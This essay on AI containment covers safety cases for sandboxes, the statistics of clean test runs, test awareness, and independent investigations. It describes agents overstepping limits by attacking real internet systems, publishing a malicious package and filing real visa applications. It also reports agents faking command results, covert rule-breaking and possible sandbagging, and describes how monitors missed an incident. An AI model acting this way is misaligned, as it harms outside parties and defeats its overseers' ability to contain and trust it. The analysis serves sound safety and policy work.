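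One respondent disputed this account, seeing broad agreement that boxing could not hold improving systems for long, but none that it was pointless in the meantime. The respondent thought good boxing might still gain a few months or even years, and noted that people discussing WebGPT had recently argued for keeping AI systems off the internet.

The 2014 post also shows that some forum members still supported boxing after the early role-plays. Its author thought it "absurd" that anyone would fail the AI-box experiment, but admitted to understanding how a gatekeeper could. One commenter recommended making systems safe by leaving things out, comparing this to a nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because it lacks the necessary parts. Trail of Bits' 2026 test of virtual machines supports this advice.

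Still, like the commenter who remembered a loss of interest, Falkovich had the impression that people on LessWrong treated containment "as impossible while alignment merely very difficult". Falkovich asked why the same objection didn't apply to both, since a very unfamiliar AI could be misaligned, as well as escape, in ways nobody had considered. One answer is that successful alignment would remove the adversary, whereas a container has to keep working against one. But developers can't yet confirm that alignment has succeeded, so they have reason to work on both.

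These are a few people's impressions, and nobody appears to have measured how forum opinion changed. Forum opinion also probably did little to cause the failures of 2026. Security professionals had been recommending isolation for decades, and companies had commercial reasons to give agents more access whatever people on LessWrong thought. But the commenter's proposed limits were sensible. Allowing only requests that read pages would have made it harder for AISI's agents to message strangers, although even a request to read a page can carry some information out.

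### How to answer a dismissal

A good reply to a one-line dismissal grants what is true in it, supplies the missing premise, and identifies what observation would settle the disagreement. *Can we just pull the plug?* supplies the missing premise well by explaining why companies may not want to shut a model down. It would be more persuasive if it also described what a company would have to do to show that it could and would do so.

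"Just unplug it" is right to the extent that developers can stop a system that runs only on machines they control. A longer analysis might also cover who will notice the problem, whether that person can stop the system without waiting for permission, and where every copy is running. An unannounced drill could test some of this. If staff stopped every copy within minutes of a realistic alarm, the case for relying on shutdown would be much stronger, at least for systems that had not spread elsewhere.

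A defender of containment could answer the claim that "a smarter system will always get out" by agreeing that keepers can't list every escape route, then asking how much smarter the system is and what connections it has. The two sides would have to agree on the answers before testing a container. Otherwise the pessimist could dismiss any success by saying the system wasn't smart enough, and the optimist could dismiss any escape by saying the developer should have built a better container.

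## What evidence would show that a containment measure works?

A developer who relies on a containment measure should be able to explain why it will work. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A safety case for containment has to specify the AI model, everything the model can connect to, and how much risk is acceptable. Without these details, a claim such as "our sandbox is secure" is too vague to test.

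### A safety case for the programming test

In the programming test described earlier, the agent repairs a faulty program and may contact only a package server. Suppose the developer plans 1,000 runs and wants to claim that the agents will harm nothing outside their virtual machines. A simple argument for this claim would rest on four narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
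| The virtual machine can contact only the package server | Attempts to reach other addresses from inside it, before the first run | Nobody changes the network rules afterwards |
| The package server does nothing for agents except hand out packages | Read-only access; attacks on the server by security staff and other models | The agent can't find a flaw that the testers missed |
| The agent can't break out of the virtual machine | Escape attempts by a model at least as capable | The testing model tried its hardest |
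| If a barrier fails, staff will stop the runs before they do harm | Unannounced drills that end with the runs stopped | Somebody with authority is always on duty |

The package server is the barrier most likely to fail, since it is complicated software that every run shares. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that over the whole series there is a 0.1% chance that the network rules are wrong, a 5% chance that an agent exploits the server, and a 0.5% chance that one breaks out of its virtual machine. The chance that at least one barrier fails is then at most 5.6%, mostly because of the server. If staff respond too late 30% of the time, the chance of harm is at most about 1.7%.

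A perfect virtual machine would reduce that only to about 1.5%. Copying the packages into each machine beforehand and disconnecting the server would reduce it to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, and a real developer's estimates would also be uncertain, but the server would still be the first thing to fix even if its true figure were 2%.

A safety case should also include expiry conditions, such as the developer switching to a new model or updating the server. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and was slow to reconsider. A written rule ending that permission once a model passed a certain hacking test might have prompted an earlier review.

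The nearest public examples are Anthropic's risk reports, which cover more than the risk of a breakout. METR (2025) found the evidence in a report on sabotage clearly presented and "reasonably complete", and thought the company's redactions were justified on balance. A later report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticising the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. Reviewers could make that criticism only because Anthropic had written its argument down.

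### What clean runs can establish

If each run has the same chance *p* of a containment failure and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is under one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A developer that wanted less than a 1% chance of any failure in Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have needed a failure rate of about one in 14 million, as calculated earlier. Showing this by testing alone would take about 42 million clean runs, or roughly 300 test runs for every real one.

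If a containment measure fails once in 300 test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if it never fails. The developer can fix the flaw, but must then run new tests because the repaired container is a different system.

The formula also makes a container look better than it is if the runs are related. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the task, the developer effectively has 30 results, which support only a claim of "under 10%".

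Failures that nobody notices have a similar effect. If a search finds only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is under 2%. Even serious failures can go unnoticed. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had written so often that everything was simulated that the monitors, like the model, treated the situation as simulated.

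The biggest gap is usually between the number of runs and the number of escape attempts. If agents try to escape in only 1% of runs, 300,000 runs without an escape include about 3,000 failed attempts, which show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a later model tries to escape in half of its runs, the sandbox could fail in as many as one in 2,000 runs, even if the model is no more skilled and the sandbox is unchanged.

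Developers can get the same evidence about escape attempts from 3,000 runs in which they tell a capable model to escape. They don't need statistics for properties that stay the same from run to run. For example, they can check a network rule with one request from inside the sandbox. Thousands of uneventful runs might not reveal an open connection if no agent tries it.

Repeating a run can correct a misleading impression left by a single result. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, which looked like a sign of progress. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The company now thinks the first result may have been luck.

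### Why incident rates can't be compared

Any failure rates or rankings of the organisations based on the 2026 disclosures depend on what each organisation searched. The next table shows how large this effect is.

| | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, wider search | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an incident | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 122 runs |
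| Apparent rate | One in 23,500 | One in 69 million | About 8% |
| What the records were | Cybersecurity tests where internet access was possible | Many kinds of testing and training | One hard hacking challenge with open internet access |
| What counted | Breaking into real outside systems | Incidents at least as severe as those already known | Any action on the live internet beyond the test's scope |

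Anthropic found an additional incident between its searches, yet its apparent incident rate fell to about 1/2,900 of the earlier figure. The rate fell because the company had added hundreds of millions of records in which an incident was less likely or impossible, not because its models had become safer. BTW Media similarly describes the July figure as the scope of a review, not a failure rate. The runs differed in model, task, date and opportunity, and nobody had designed them as an experiment.

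The definitions also differ. AISI's most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code, which a maintainer refused. An organisation that counted only successful break-ins might have left it out. Treating AISI's 122 runs as independent gives a plausible range of about 4% to 15% for the true rate, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind.

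Lists of incidents are even less suitable for ranking companies. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the cases came from METR's own evaluations. After a quick review, staff picked the most interesting ones from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A company that published less would appear less often.

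A fair comparison would give different models the same tasks, permissions and number of attempts, and use one definition of failure. AISI came closest by testing seven models on the same two simulated networks.

### Why clean tests may mislead

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on records of agents at work, and tests of agents matter most for containment.

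In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the o3 model not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model often wrote that somebody was testing its alignment, and the researchers showed experimentally that this belief itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

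In the 2026 incidents, the same kind of belief seems to have made models behave worse. Anthropic's models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and attacked it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the two newer models it tested took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too.

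A model may behave better than usual if it thinks people are judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks the situation isn't real, so developers can't apply a standard correction for test awareness. AISI could not be certain when its agents knew they were acting in the real world.

Researchers can change the evidence a model sees and watch whether its actions change. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 transcript. Making it clearer that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear limits in the instructions would therefore probably help with Claude Opus 4.7, but a developer shouldn't count on them with Mythos 5.

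A model's awareness that it is being tested has less effect on evidence about the sandbox itself, because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the model believes. But the model's beliefs affect how often and how hard it tries to escape, and a model that holds back will make a weak barrier look strong. OpenAI has doubts about detecting deliberate underperformance by GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to run escape tests with several models and with human attackers.

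The setting may also change in ways that look trivial. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Runs without incident on a working practice form, however many, would have provided little evidence of what the model would do when the form was missing.

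Testing a containment measure on one model doesn't show that it will contain the model's successor. Astra solved more than twice the share of Irregular's hard security challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even if a sandbox had withstood thousands of escape attempts by Sol, a developer would need to test it again before using it to contain Astra.

### Who supplies the evidence

A developer's own report draws on the fullest records, but the developer chooses what to publish and has an interest in looking good. The developer may also be wrong without meaning to mislead. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. After weeks of further work, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness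 in the models.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and they may try attacks the developer didn't think of. They usually have less time and access than the developer's staff, and their findings apply to the version they tested. AISI's incident shows that outside testers need good containment too.

An independent investigation can compare a company's account of an actual failure with the records and supply missing details. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's account omitted the prompt it had given the agents. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, reported that OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only one specified software flaw and told it that other approaches would fail the task. In an estimated 30–40% of cases, the benchmark's target could not be attacked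 through that flaw.

But an investigation of this kind starts with a failure that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many others went unnoticed or how often the container worked.

### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The extra visits increased the number of transcripts they had from about 285 to about 1,300, which they believe captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

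OpenAI set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour but very little about which containment measures can be trusted.

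OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the investigators' work. The investigators say the report points out every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. Any investigator who depends on the company for the next invitation would face the same pressure.

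They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They therefore could not do the kind of experiment that Anthropic performed on its transcripts. Such experiments matter because the right remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that asks for approval before destructive actions should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

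With so much to read in six days, the investigators handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages, and they could check only some of them. They caught one copy of the model overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear it was malicious.

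In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though a command had produced a result that it had not. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, and they saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries.

METR has since agreed on wider terms with Anthropic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires.

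| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Agreed with Anthropic | What METR recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend | Weeks or months |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, from dates that OpenAI set | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents | Complete transcripts or environments, and searches of training data |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information | Interviews with staff |

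METR also wants investigators to be able to run every model involved. For the deepest investigations, it suggests retraining a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which could be very expensive.

### Calls for guaranteed access

Both companies let investigators in voluntarily. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena have proposed a US federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could work with outside experts such as METR. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. They object that the people who examined the Hugging Face attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

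Existing rules don't guarantee an independent investigation after an incident. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

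GovAI recommends independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training and testing. Including near misses would produce much more evidence. If one breakout in 50 led to serious harm, investigators who looked only at serious harm would miss 49 of every 50 chances to learn why a barrier failed. The brief also recommends rules requiring developers to preserve certain data, and follow-up checks that they made the repairs they promised.

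Compulsory powers might make staff more guarded about what they write down or admit. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Too much protection, however, would weaken the case for making developers liable for the damage their agents do.

Several US proposals would supply parts of such a system. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports on a November proposal for a standing board. Another bill would require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits like these could check a safety case before anything goes wrong,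 whereas a review board would mostly examine failures after they happen.

The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The government would learn from a disclosure that a container had failed, but finding out why takes access and money. An investigator that wanted to repeat the six-day analysis at OpenAI without relying on the company would need its own computing budget and a way to read the transcripts without using one of the models under investigation.
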